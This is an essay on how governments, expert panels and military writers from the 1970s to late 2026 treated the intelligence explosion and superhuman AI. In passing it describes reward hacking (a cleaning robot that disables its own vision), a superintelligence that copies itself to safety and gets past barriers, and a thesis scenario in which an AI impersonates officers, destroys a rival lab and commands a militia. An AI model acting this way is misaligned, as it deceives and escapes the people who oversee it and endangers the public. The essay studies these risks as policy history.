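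The House later passed the bill, which authorised $2.36 billion over three years, according to Datamation's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill*. The Senate's hearing on its own version, held on 1 May, was published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 189, 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2006). Senator George Allen opened with foreign competition from Japan, Europe, Russia, Korea and China. His co-sponsor, Ron Wyden, complained that many Americans still thought nanotechnology was science fiction, and pointed to printers and inks that companies in Oregon were already making. Sponsors trying to show that nanotechnology was real had little reason to say much about superhuman machines.

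In the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* of 2003, the U.S. Congress required the national nanotechnology programme to ensure that the technology's ethical, legal and environmental effects were considered, including its use in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The programme had to fund research on such concerns, include them in the work of its research centres, and consult the public through citizens' panels and similar events. The clause was still in the statute after Congress amended it in December 2022.

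The law also ordered a one-time study of how to develop nanotechnology responsibly. The study's listed subjects include self-replicating machines, the enhancement of human intelligence, and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* took its committee's brief directly from the Act.

Congress had therefore gone beyond hearing about superhuman AI and ordered other people to consider it, but the order was weak. Congress described a machine more capable than people but not how such a machine might build its successors. The instructions for the one-time study mention only "artificial intelligence", so the reviewers could have met them by discussing ordinary software. The annual report to Congress had to give the programme's spending on societal concerns, but the law did not require a separate figure for AI, so an agency could comply by studying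 only other concerns, such as the toxicity of sunscreen.

The order also covered only AI that came out of nanotechnology. Good's argument does not depend on any particular hardware, and an intelligence explosion driven by better software on conventional chips would have fallen outside the programme.

### The 2007 study

The Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology* (2007) discusses the singularity more fully than any other congressional document of these years. Joseph Kennedy, a senior economist, signed the twenty-page study, which appeared under the name of Representative Jim Saxton, the committee's ranking Republican. It is better evidence of what Kennedy thought and was allowed to publish than of what the committee's members concluded.

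Kennedy borrowed his framework from Roco, who had until recently chaired the government's nanotechnology subcommittee. Roco divided the field's development into four generations of products. The first, from 2000 to 2005, would be passive materials such as transparent sunscreens. Structures that change during use would follow, then systems of many such parts, and finally, from 2015 to 2020, devices designed molecule by molecule. Kennedy added a possible fifth stage, "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)".

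The year 2020 is therefore the end of Roco's timetable, not a forecast about AI. Kennedy opened the study by saying that some futurists expected life to change radically around the middle of the century. Kurzweil, whose book Kennedy cited on the singularity, gave the year as 2045.

Kennedy explained the term by saying, incorrectly, that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where the growth rate becomes almost infinite. In ordinary exponential growth, which is Kurzweil's own basic model (dx/dt = kx), x grows by the same proportion in every period and never reaches infinity at a finite date. It would do so only if the proportional rate rose as x rose, as in dx/dt = kx². A reader of the study could easily conclude that any steady trend in computing ends in a singularity, even without machines that do research.

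He then named three assumptions that seemed to lie behind such predictions:

- Material demand and competition will keep driving technology forward.
- AI will advance until computers speed up scientific discovery, and intelligent machines will make discoveries too complex for people.
- Technology can solve most of today's problems, including scarcity, disease and environmental damage, and if people cannot find the solutions, their computers will.

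The assumption about AI comes close to recursive self-improvement, but Kennedy described machines speeding up science in general and did not mention that they might improve their own design. He also did not say whether he found any of the three assumptions plausible. He said nanotechnology would matter enormously "whether or not one believes in the Singularity". He expected daily life to change more slowly than science, because companies take years to reorganise around an invention. They had needed over a decade to go from replacing typewriters with computers to rebuilding supply chains around the internet.

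Later in the study, however, Kennedy did take a side on the danger. He wrote that Joy feared, among other things, that advances in computing would create an intelligence superior to ours, "which may not act solely in our interest". Kennedy trusted Joy's sense of where technology was heading much more than his predictions of harm. He argued that technology had so far done far more good than damage, that society had always found ways to manage the worst dangers, and that nobody could avoid this one without giving up the benefits of automation.

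This is an assessment, though a very short one, and it accepts that superior machines may well come. Its appeal to history is weak because in every earlier case the people managing the danger were more intelligent than what they were managing, and Joy's worry was that this would stop being true. Kennedy's argument against abstaining is stronger, though it shows only that a complete halt would have serious disadvantages. He supported more research on the health effects of nanoparticles but did not consider research on how to control superior machines.

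The paragraph on the singularity, on the fifth and sixth pages, takes up roughly one page of the twenty together with the reply to Joy and a few lines on progress in AI. None of the recommendations concerns machine intelligence. Kennedy wanted the office that coordinated nanotechnology research to have an independent budget, products that contain nanomaterials to be labeled, and companies to be required to give their safety tests to the Food and Drug Administration. More generally, he advised against trying to steer technology by "a collective political process", which he thought was no better a guide to the future than the market.

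Two blogs picked out different parts of the study. Christine, a blogger at the pro-nanotechnology Foresight Institute, quoted the singularity passage and answered "Yes indeed" to Kennedy's remark on how much the technology would matter. Technology Law Source, written for readers with a professional interest in regulation, summarised the proposals on labelling, safety tests and the budget. It noted that Kennedy had disposed of "existential concerns" such as runaway nanomachines, but it didn't mention the singularity. Two posts are a small sample, but the singularity paragraph carried no recommendation, so a lawyer advising clients had good reason to skip it.

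### Why so little followed

A possible explanation is that officials treated the idea as a distant result of another technology, so no agency had to assess it. That fits Kennedy's timetable and NASA, whose volunteers invited Vinge to help them think about space. It does not quite fit the 2003 law, since the nanotechnology programme had a duty to consider superhuman AI. Linking the question to nanotechnology left it with people whose main work was on other subjects and who had more pressing things to study.

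Kennedy's study shows how the question could then disappear. He cited the 2003 Act without mentioning its clause on AI. He listed the programme's official activities on social questions, which by then covered health and safety, education, and social, economic, ethical and legal "broad implications". He also drew several times on the National Research Council's 2006 review of the programme for the toxicity of particles and coordination between agencies, but not for machine intelligence. He observed that there was "relatively little serious debate among policymakers" about long-term threats to mankind's existence. As a congressional economist he was well placed to know, and he seems to have regarded the lack of debate as reasonable.

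The distance of the dates is a less convincing part of the explanation. In 2007 the year 2020 was thirteen years away, and Kennedy wrote that new discoveries take ten to twelve years to become products. By that timetable, the science behind the last stage before the singularity was already starting to come out of laboratories, so anyone who took the dates literally should have wanted an assessment soon. It is more likely that officials did not take them literally and used "the singularity" as a label for whatever came after the last stage they could plan for. In 2008 a scientific society, not a government agency, convened a group of experts to consider the long-term future of AI.

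Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008 and based it at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where Stoker had been working when she put her question to the panel. Google was an early sponsor. In 2009 the school began to teach graduate students, and then executives, about AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and other fast-moving fields. NASA did not endorse the idea of a singularity by hosting the school, just as it had not by hosting the 1993 symposium. The school did introduce the word "singularity" to people who ran companies, but because Kurzweil was a co-founder, they are more likely to have heard about accelerating technology in general than about a machine that designs its own successor.

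## Why did official expert panels set the question aside?

In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional body for AI researchers, convened a panel that discussed the intelligence explosion by name and doubted that one would happen. Five other reviews of AI, from a British one in 1973 to a European one in 2019, also gave the question little or no priority. The reviewers mostly reasoned that nobody knew how to build a general intelligence, that one was decades away, and that harms already visible mattered more. Some also worried that alarm would hurt the field.

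### Reviews commissioned for other purposes

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in the country, had to decide which AI projects to support. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, for advice. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. In his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, he promised only to describe how the subject looked to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He wrote alone, but the council published the survey with comments by four other scientists, as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). One of the four, Donald Michie, had worked with I. J. Good at Bletchley Park.

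Lighthill's main technical objection was that AI programs search through possibilities, which multiply so quickly as a problem grows that a method that works on a toy problem fails on a real one. Researchers had also written to him that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he answered that it would be wise to check the field's earlier predictions against its performance. That was a fair reason to doubt the date, but it has no bearing on what would happen if a machine did become good at designing machines, a question the council hadn't asked. British support for AI shrank after the survey, and researchers remembered that overpromising could hurt them.

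The Pentagon's 2017 review was also about where to put money. The office of the assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering sponsored it, and JASON, an independent group of scientists that has long advised the American government, carried it out. JASON's report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, defined AGI as research that seeks to build machines that can do any task a human might do. It advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI "modest" because the area was not advancing rapidly. It also recommended spending much more on AI that assists people.

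JASON traced public fears of an existential threat to "dire predictions about one small area of research", and cited the entrepreneur Elon Musk as an example. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2017), JASON argued that existing weapons with some autonomy were not even a small step towards machines that set their own goals. But it also found deep neural networks, the technology behind the recent advances, "almost unknowably intricate". The networks failed in ways that people had little intuition for, and it was unclear whether engineers could verify them as they verify other software. JASON treated this as an obstacle to using AI in weapons, but it would be a worse problem in a system more capable than the people inspecting it.

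The study's scope was narrow. JASON's briefings were all unclassified and came largely from academics, according to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. A Defense Department spokesperson said officials carefully considered every JASON report alongside the department's own assessments. Steven Aftergood, who had first publicised the study, called JASON's reports an influential but purely advisory "reality check" for the Pentagon.

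Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) addressed a broader audience but asked an even narrower question. Its standing committee forms a panel every five years, and it asked the first to consider life in a typical North American city in 2030. The panel's seventeen members included AI researchers from universities and companies, as well as scholars of law, economics and policy. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), covered eight areas, including transport, health care and entertainment. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", which AI100 (2016) emphasised when presenting the results. The panel wrote that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to do so in the near future.

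This reassurance covers only the near term. It also depends on machines lacking lasting goals of their own, but Good's argument does not require them to have such goals. People could direct every cycle of the loop by asking each system to help design the next. JASON's distinction between weapons and machines with a will also leaves out this possibility. Both panels had good answers to the fear of a robot revolt, but an intelligence explosion could begin without a revolt and could go wrong in other ways.

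### Three verdicts on self-improving machines

The AAAI panel, the White House and a European expert group came closer to Good's question. AAAI's president commissioned a study of the long-term effects of AI research, including the prospect of machines that AAAI described as surpassing human intelligence in a variety of ways. The panel's brief, as given in AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, was to examine "the myths and potential realities" behind public anxieties. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel of leading AI researchers, who corresponded for several months and then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. They chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

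In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) defined the intelligence explosion much as Good had. They reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The panel still wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted to define different kinds of explosion precisely enough to study how likely and how dangerous each would be.

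The interim report gives very little of the reasoning behind its verdict. Horvitz and Selman observed that the biologists of 1975 had faced sudden advances and a moratorium on research, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its practitioners found somewhat disappointing. That explains why the panel felt no urgency, but it is weaker evidence against an explosion, which could follow a long period of slow progress if machines had to pass a threshold before they could do useful research. The panel also suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", although some members thought the idea of an explosion still needed a proper definition.

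In October 2016 the White House published a report that assessed the idea more clearly than any earlier government document known to discuss it. A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council wrote the report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, after five public workshops and 161 responses to a request for information. The subcommittee included representatives of the Defense Department, the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Security Council. The report described the same loop as Good, with machines that "quickly race far ahead of humans", and acknowledged that people could lose control of their destiny at best and become extinct at worst.

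The subcommittee then gave several reasons for leaving policy alone:

- A "broad chasm" separated existing AI from general AI, and decades of attempts to cross it by extending existing methods had made little headway.
- Private experts agreed that general AI was at least decades away, and the government concurred.
- Explosive growth might not be possible. Machine intelligence could keep increasing gradually even after it had surpassed ours.
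- Almost exactly the same near-term policies were right whether or not the fears were justified, so officials should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on longer-term capabilities.

The council concluded that fears of superintelligence "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". It still recommended that the subcommittee watch for milestones on the way to general AI and report regularly to senior officials. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the control of superhuman machines, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) and singled out the support for longer-term research.

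President Obama discussed the same question in an interview published on 12 October, the date on the council's report. He was guest-editing an issue of *Wired* and had chosen to talk to Joi Ito, the director of MIT's Media Lab, according to MIT News. The magazine's editor asked him about the concern of Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that AI might outpace our ability to understand it. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, reproduced the exchange. Obama thought that machines taking over was a "reasonably long way away", Jack Crosbie reported for Inverse. According to Futurism, his directive to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry instead about hostile states and other groups breaking into computer systems.

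Obama gave the example of a dangerous self-teaching algorithm whose only job was to obtain nuclear launch codes. In 1962, Schlesinger had used a term close to "self-teaching" for computers that would run Soviet factories, which were less dangerous but just as specialised. Ito said a few people gave general AI a fairly high chance of arriving within ten years, but he expected it to need a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could watch for. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord. His remarks show that the idea of runaway AI had reached a president. He had thought about his priorities and, by saying "yet", was putting the question off until later.

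The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence began with a specific warning and later made it vaguer. The Commission appointed the group's 52 members in 2018, mainly from companies, universities and civil society, to draft ethical guidelines and recommend policies. Their draft of December 2018 had a paragraph on longer-term concerns, including artificial general intelligence that recursively improves itself without supervision. The members considered such scenarios speculative and very improbable at the time, but potentially very harmful, and proposed putting resources into reducing the uncertainty. They invited the public to comment on the paragraph.

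In the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, the group dropped the reference to recursive self-improvement. A footnote listed general AI and superintelligence among the concerns that some people hold but "many others believe" are unrealistic. The main text still called for regular assessments but no longer proposed spending resources.

One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the guidelines in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019). He wrote that the group had only four ethicists and that industry dominated it. He and a colleague had spent months drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, but other members pressed to soften the language until the term disappeared. He also complained that the guidelines ignored long-term risks, but still considered them the best in the world.

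Metzinger's account is first-hand, but it is one side of a dispute. His main examples of red lines were lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state, and his account does not establish who removed the words on self-improvement or why. The change may have come from the more than 500 comments the Commission received on the draft. Metzinger's charge that the group ignored long-term risks is also too strong, since the call for regular assessments survived. The guidelines state that the group's members supported the overall framework but did not necessarily agree with every sentence.

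### No known route, at least decades away

The panels were right at the time that nobody knew how to build general AI. That was a reason not to expect a superhuman machine within a year, but a much weaker reason not to expect one within two decades. The White House subcommittee itself noted that progress could suddenly surprise experts. On a well-known test of image recognition, the best program's error rate had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%.

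The argument also assumes that general AI must come before self-improvement. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology writer, questioned this order in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that AI can automate the tasks of AI research, so many specialised systems working together could speed up their own field even if no single system rewrites itself. If he is right, the chasm between narrow and general AI is no safeguard against an intelligence explosion, because people can build this feedback loop with narrow AI.

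The White House subcommittee documented another weakness of "decades" estimates in its own footnotes. A review had found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The subcommittee also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level general AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. Yet the letter at the front of the report, co-signed by the president's science adviser John Holdren, called its arrival within twenty years, meaning by 2036, "very unlikely". A researcher who gave even odds for 2040 could agree with the letter only by placing nearly all of that probability between 2036 and 2040. In a follow-up report on jobs two months later, the White House wrote "unlikely" instead of "very unlikely", although this may have been only an editor's choice.

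Even if the panels were right about the dates, governments would have reason to begin early if preparation is slow. Researchers told the White House that major advances in computer science take fifteen years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If methods for controlling superhuman machines took as long, a government that expected such machines in twenty years would have about five years to spare. Negotiating treaties and setting up regulators can also take many years.

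The best argument for setting the question aside is that early work may be wasted. A safety method designed for the search programs Lighthill reviewed would be of little use with neural networks, so it can make sense to wait until the technology is better understood. By 2016, however, researchers could already study the problem in existing systems. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, spoke at one of the White House workshops about a paper that uses a cleaning robot as its example. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. The subcommittee quoted the paper at length, so it knew of research that didn't depend on predicting when general AI would arrive.

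Watching for milestones is a reasonable compromise between starting at once and waiting, as long as somebody acts when one is reached. Researchers told the subcommittee that a major milestone would be "transfer learning", in which a system trained to translate English into Spanish could apply what it had learned to translating Chinese into French or writing poetry in Russian. Language models now do all of these. The subcommittee also foresaw that commercial competition might make laboratories more secretive and progress harder to monitor, but it recommended only that industry keep the government informed.

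### Nearer harms and the cost of alarm

The White House's most original argument was that the same policies would be right in either case. This was largely correct for research, since work on making AI reliable and understandable helps with a biased hiring program and might help with a superhuman one. It was wrong for measures that only a serious danger would justify, such as an agreement between rival states to slow down or a duty on companies to reveal their most advanced systems. Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines, made the case for disclosure in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and he thought the White House's recommendations on openness were weak because it had underestimated the technology.

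Hibbard suspected that the officials knew better and wrote as they did "to avoid alarming the public", but he offered no evidence. The researchers' concern about public alarm is better documented. The AAAI panel planned to reassure people, and JASON feared that the term "autonomous weapons" would add to public confusion. Stone and colleagues warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear, it could make mistakes that slowed AI's development or drove it underground, and that impeded work on making it safe.

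That last worry is legitimate, because unfounded panic can do harm, and a field that had already lost funding after broken promises had reason to discourage new exaggerations. But whether a warning does harm is a separate question from whether it is true. AI researchers who depend on public trust have an interest in reassuring people, just as people who raise money for safety research have an interest in alarming them. Having such an interest doesn't make either side wrong, so both have to be judged on their reasons. The panels published few of theirs.

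The agreement among the panels is also less impressive than it looks, because their members and sources overlapped. Oren Etzioni and Sarit Kraus sat on both the AAAI and Stanford panels, and Horvitz co-chaired the AAAI panel and founded the Stanford study. The White House subcommittee cited both efforts, and JASON relied largely on academic briefings. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, passed the shared view on to legislators in November 2019, writing in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* that experts "generally agree" that general AI was many decades away. A member of Congress could easily have counted five or six separate opinions when the view was closer to that of one community.

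Before the White House and JASON reported a settled expert view, Selman, a co-chair of the AAAI panel, had already described AI researchers as changing their minds. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a later talk, he recalled that the panel had seen no need for immediate action, and that the warnings of risk had come from outside the field and seemed too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

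### The position in late 2026

Developers now report that AI does a growing part of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

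An outside test found a similar limit. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that AI agents are further along in engineering than in judging what is worth concluding, and Good's loop requires both.

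None of the panels described the current situation, in which AI systems do much of the work of AI research while experts still disagree about whether general AI is near. Many experts' timelines are still close to the panels'. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of those surveyed would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, put its arrival at 2050, 34 years after the White House said "at least decades". The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

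Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An intelligence explosion would require machines to excel at AI research, which they might do before they meet that standard in other fields, such as law. An explosion could therefore begin before 2050 even if a forecast of AGI in that year is correct. A rising share of automated research does not by itself show that an explosion is under way.

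The AAAI returned to the subject in 2025, when its presidential panel gave AGI its own chapter. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) records that the panel's first public discussion was about AGI. In a survey for the AAAI (2025) report, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* similarly argues that companies are "not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity, in contrast to the industry consensus that AGI will arrive by 2030 or sooner. These doubts about how to reach AGI resemble those raised in 2016, though developers can now also combine scaling with other methods.

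The warnings no longer come mainly from outside the field. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks made the recent advances possible, joined Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and others in a public warning in September 2026. In a 2026 paper, Horvitz, who had reported the AAAI panel's scepticism in 2009, joined Chan and colleagues in asking governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. In October 2016 the White House thought human-level machines very unlikely within twenty years, a period that ends in October 2036.

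## What have armed forces made of the idea since the Cold War?

The idea of an intelligence explosion has reached American staff colleges and military journals, but there is little sign that it has changed what the armed forces plan or buy. A few officers and scholars have written about it there since about 2017, and some have complained that their profession was not taking it seriously. Congress has since ordered senior Pentagon officials to study artificial general intelligence (AGI) and report by the end of January 2027. Chinese military writers have used the word "singularity", but to mean combat that moves too fast for people to follow.

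### Writing inside the American military

In about 2017, Patrick Sullivan, a lieutenant colonel studying at the US Army War College, wrote an essay for War Room, the college's online journal. He considered an intelligence explosion realistic and expected companies to build a superintelligence before governments did, because they had more users, larger investments and freer movement of ideas. He doubted that the US government could stop or redirect them. He thought a superintelligence could wipe people out without malice, either by competing with them for resources while pursuing a harmless goal or because it concluded from a single encounter that they threatened its survival.

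Sullivan thought the best reason to prepare was the consequences of being wrong. That argument justifies some preparation, but it can't show how much, because it applies to any catastrophe, however improbable. He asked for a strategy that would define the risks, control applications of AI as far as possible and include "effective hedges" against a hostile machine. He did not describe a hedge, and it is hard to see what one would be, since he also argued that a superintelligence would get past any barrier people put in its way. The one reader who commented on the essay suggested adding a premise about the younger generation's ease with computers.

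*Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), a master's thesis by an army major at the US Army Command and General Staff College, assumes that people could control a superintelligence. It quotes Good's best-known passage, including the condition that the machine be docile. It also assumes that AGI would arrive by 2035 and superintelligence by 2040, and that an adversary of the United States would have it first. Hopkins chose these assumptions because they seemed to create the greatest risk, not as a forecast.

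In his scenario, the head of a technology company controls the machine. It holds back competitors by inciting protesters to burn down an American AI laboratory and erasing the backups. In April 2040 it telephones a Chinese general and an American admiral in the voices of people they trust, and each sends out aircraft to meet an attack the other side never planned. That autumn it recruits and commands an American militia through a messaging app. The executive then presents the machine to the United Nations, where it asks the ambassadors to trust it in place of human leaders.

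Hopkins rated the danger of a domestic insurgency as "extreme", the highest level on a Pentagon scale, and the hijacking of deployed forces as "major". His ratings combine the value of what the country would lose with the severity of the loss. They do not include how likely the scenario is, so a planner could not use them to rank superintelligence against other dangers, such as a war over Taiwan.

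His practical advice does not depend on the date. He warned that the army was making itself more vulnerable by relying on digital networks, centralised command and autonomous platforms, but conceded that a force that gave these up might lose to a rival in the meantime. He wanted research on how commanders could authenticate orders if an enemy could imitate anyone's voice, and on what would happen if the government had to switch off the country's internet. He also called for regulation of AGI before anyone builds it, and for a study of whether competing states could develop it jointly.

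Hopkins left the intelligence explosion out of the scenario because he thought nobody could plan for what came after it. He treated it as the finishing line of a race. A superintelligence could copy itself to safety, so he expected rivals to attack the facilities and resources it needed in order to improve. He thought states would be willing to use more force the further ahead a rival got.

Ben Zweibelson, a war theorist who writes for Marine Corps University Press, shared that fear. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton", a single authority that makes the highest-level decisions for a civilisation. He argued that a superintelligent machine about to take that role would probably try to stop any rival machine from doing the same. Nuclear deterrence might then fail, because it relies on people on both sides sharing a human outlook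 on survival.

In 2023 Zweibelson thought such machines were decades, if not centuries, away. By February 2026 he expected them within a decade, and he called 2027 to 2030 the most volatile and crucial period (Zweibelson, 2026, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*). To illustrate the self-improvement loop, he imagined an AI that could write a good doctoral dissertation in a month. A thousand copies could write a thousand dissertations in the same time, and their discoveries could be used to build better AI. But he defined AGI as an intellect that greatly exceeds the human one. That definition leaves out the question of whether a machine that matches people would quickly surpass them, which critics of the intelligence explosion dispute.

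Zweibelson wanted the military profession to stop treating AGI as one more weapon. He argued that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear bomb, could choose goals its designers never intended, and that it might defeat a society without a battle by destroying people's shared sense of what is real. He proposed a "techno-eschatological" theory of war, which allows for a final conflict after which war as people know it ends.

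Zweibelson's policy advice was more conventional. He called for export controls on advanced chips, sanctions, tighter security at AI companies and more of the essential infrastructure in the United States. Drawing on the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, he argued that a lead over China of three to six months might be too short, while one or two years could leave time to proceed carefully. A longer lead would help only if the leading country used the time for safety, and Zweibelson warned that fear of losing could drive democracies to take reckless risks.

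These works show that the idea reached military institutions and that some of their members thought hard about it, but not that any commander or planning staff adopted any of the recommendations. In 2022 Hopkins found a "notable gap" on superintelligence in the Defense Department's literature, and the college printed a notice in his thesis that the opinions were his own. A year later Zweibelson complained of "no serious military debate" and wrote that military audiences chuckled at killer robots before moving on to more immediate matters.

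More senior leaders had some exposure to the idea. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) recounts a lecture that Adam Cutler, an AI designer at IBM, gave to leaders at US Space Command. Cutler said that two Facebook chatbots had developed their own language before programmers shut them down. He told the audience that such developments kept him up at night, and they laughed. Zweibelson concedes that the story might be overblown, and Cutler had told other military audiences that fears of robot overlords were exaggerated.

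The armed forces have meanwhile continued to automate. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Hopkins had advised caution about such dependence on automation, but had also predicted that immediate advantages would outweigh a theoretical danger.

### The "battlefield singularity"

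The Chinese idea of a battlefield "singularity" comes from writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, introduced it to many American readers in *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to CNAS's summary (CNAS, 2017), some PLA thinkers expected a point at which human cognition could no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and the tempo of combat. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute also carried the summary.

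Competition would bring about such a singularity. If one side has an officer approve each target its machine selects, while the enemy's machines fire without approval, the officer becomes the slowest part of the system. The first side then has an incentive to let its machine act unless somebody intervenes, and finally to remove the person altogether. Zweibelson describes this as people moving from "in" the loop to "on" it and then off it. An air defence system with a person "on" the loop might shoot down rockets immediately but need that person's approval to fire at an aircraft.

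Here the "loop" is a cycle of military decisions, whereas Good's loop is a cycle of machine design. Software that never improves could cause the battlefield singularity if it were fast enough, and an intelligence explosion could begin in a company's data centre in peacetime. The two could be connected, because advances in AI research might make weapons faster, but a military writer who expects one has not necessarily considered the other.

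The phrase is easy to misread in English. An American official who heard that the PLA expected a singularity could wrongly conclude that China was preparing for an intelligence explosion. Hopkins listed Kania's report in his bibliography but used "singularity" to mean the technological kind. Paul Scharre, a senior CNAS analyst, still uses the phrase in its military sense. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) attributes it to Chinese military academics and warns of catastrophe if people cede control of war. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) describes AI replacing people in much of the military and operating with a speed and complexity they cannot match.

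### Formal planning in Washington

American defence planners paid little attention to AGI for several years after JASON advised the Pentagon in 2017 to spend only modestly on it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, was a member. The commissioners urged the government to be ready to use AI throughout defence and intelligence by 2025. They concentrated on systems for particular tasks and discussed AGI only briefly, as an uncertain prospect.

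The commissioners recommended that the United States state publicly that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Governments later took up this limit in diplomacy. The commissioners were responding to automated warfare, and their recommendation would have been just as reasonable if machines were never going to design their successors.

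In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, the think tank that had surveyed experts about intelligent machines in 1964, treated AGI as a planning problem in its own right. Their paper, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, did not predict when or whether it would arrive. They argued that the possibility was plausible enough to prepare for, and identified five problems:

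- A first mover might suddenly gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's means of retaliation.
- AGI might shift economic and military power between countries more gradually.
- People without expert training might become able to build weapons of mass destruction.
- AI systems might act on their own in ways that people could not control.
- The pursuit of AGI might cause instability or war, even if the technology fell short of expectations.

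Mitre and Predd stressed that solving one problem can make another worse. A government that rushes to obtain a decisive weapon may frighten its rivals into attacking or leave too little time to make the system controllable. Their analysis is more useful to a planner than a single worst case such as Hopkins's, because it shows what each policy would give up. Zweibelson reports that Barry Pavel and colleagues explored the same uncertainty through scenarios in another RAND study of 2025. In one scenario, AGI spreads to many companies and other groups. In another, authoritarian states overtake democracies because AGI favours centralised control.

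On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Defense Department. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial*, the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would lead it. Its members would include the second-ranking officers of the services and the under secretaries for research, intelligence and procurement. These officials could change budgets and orders.

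The annual defence act kept the proposal but gave the committee a less specific name, the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported in December that the committee would still examine the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI. The act became law on 18 December 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the secretary of defense had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, and the committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

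The committee's members must forecast how advanced AI will develop, assess adversaries' progress and analyse the threats, according to Lawfare. ETO, a research group that tracks AI legislation, says they must also propose policies for adopting and governing such systems and reducing their risks, including those of systems approaching AGI. This order is much more direct than the clause on superhuman AI in the 2003 nanotechnology law. But the members could still avoid Good's question by forecasting human-level machines without considering whether those machines would speed up AI research.

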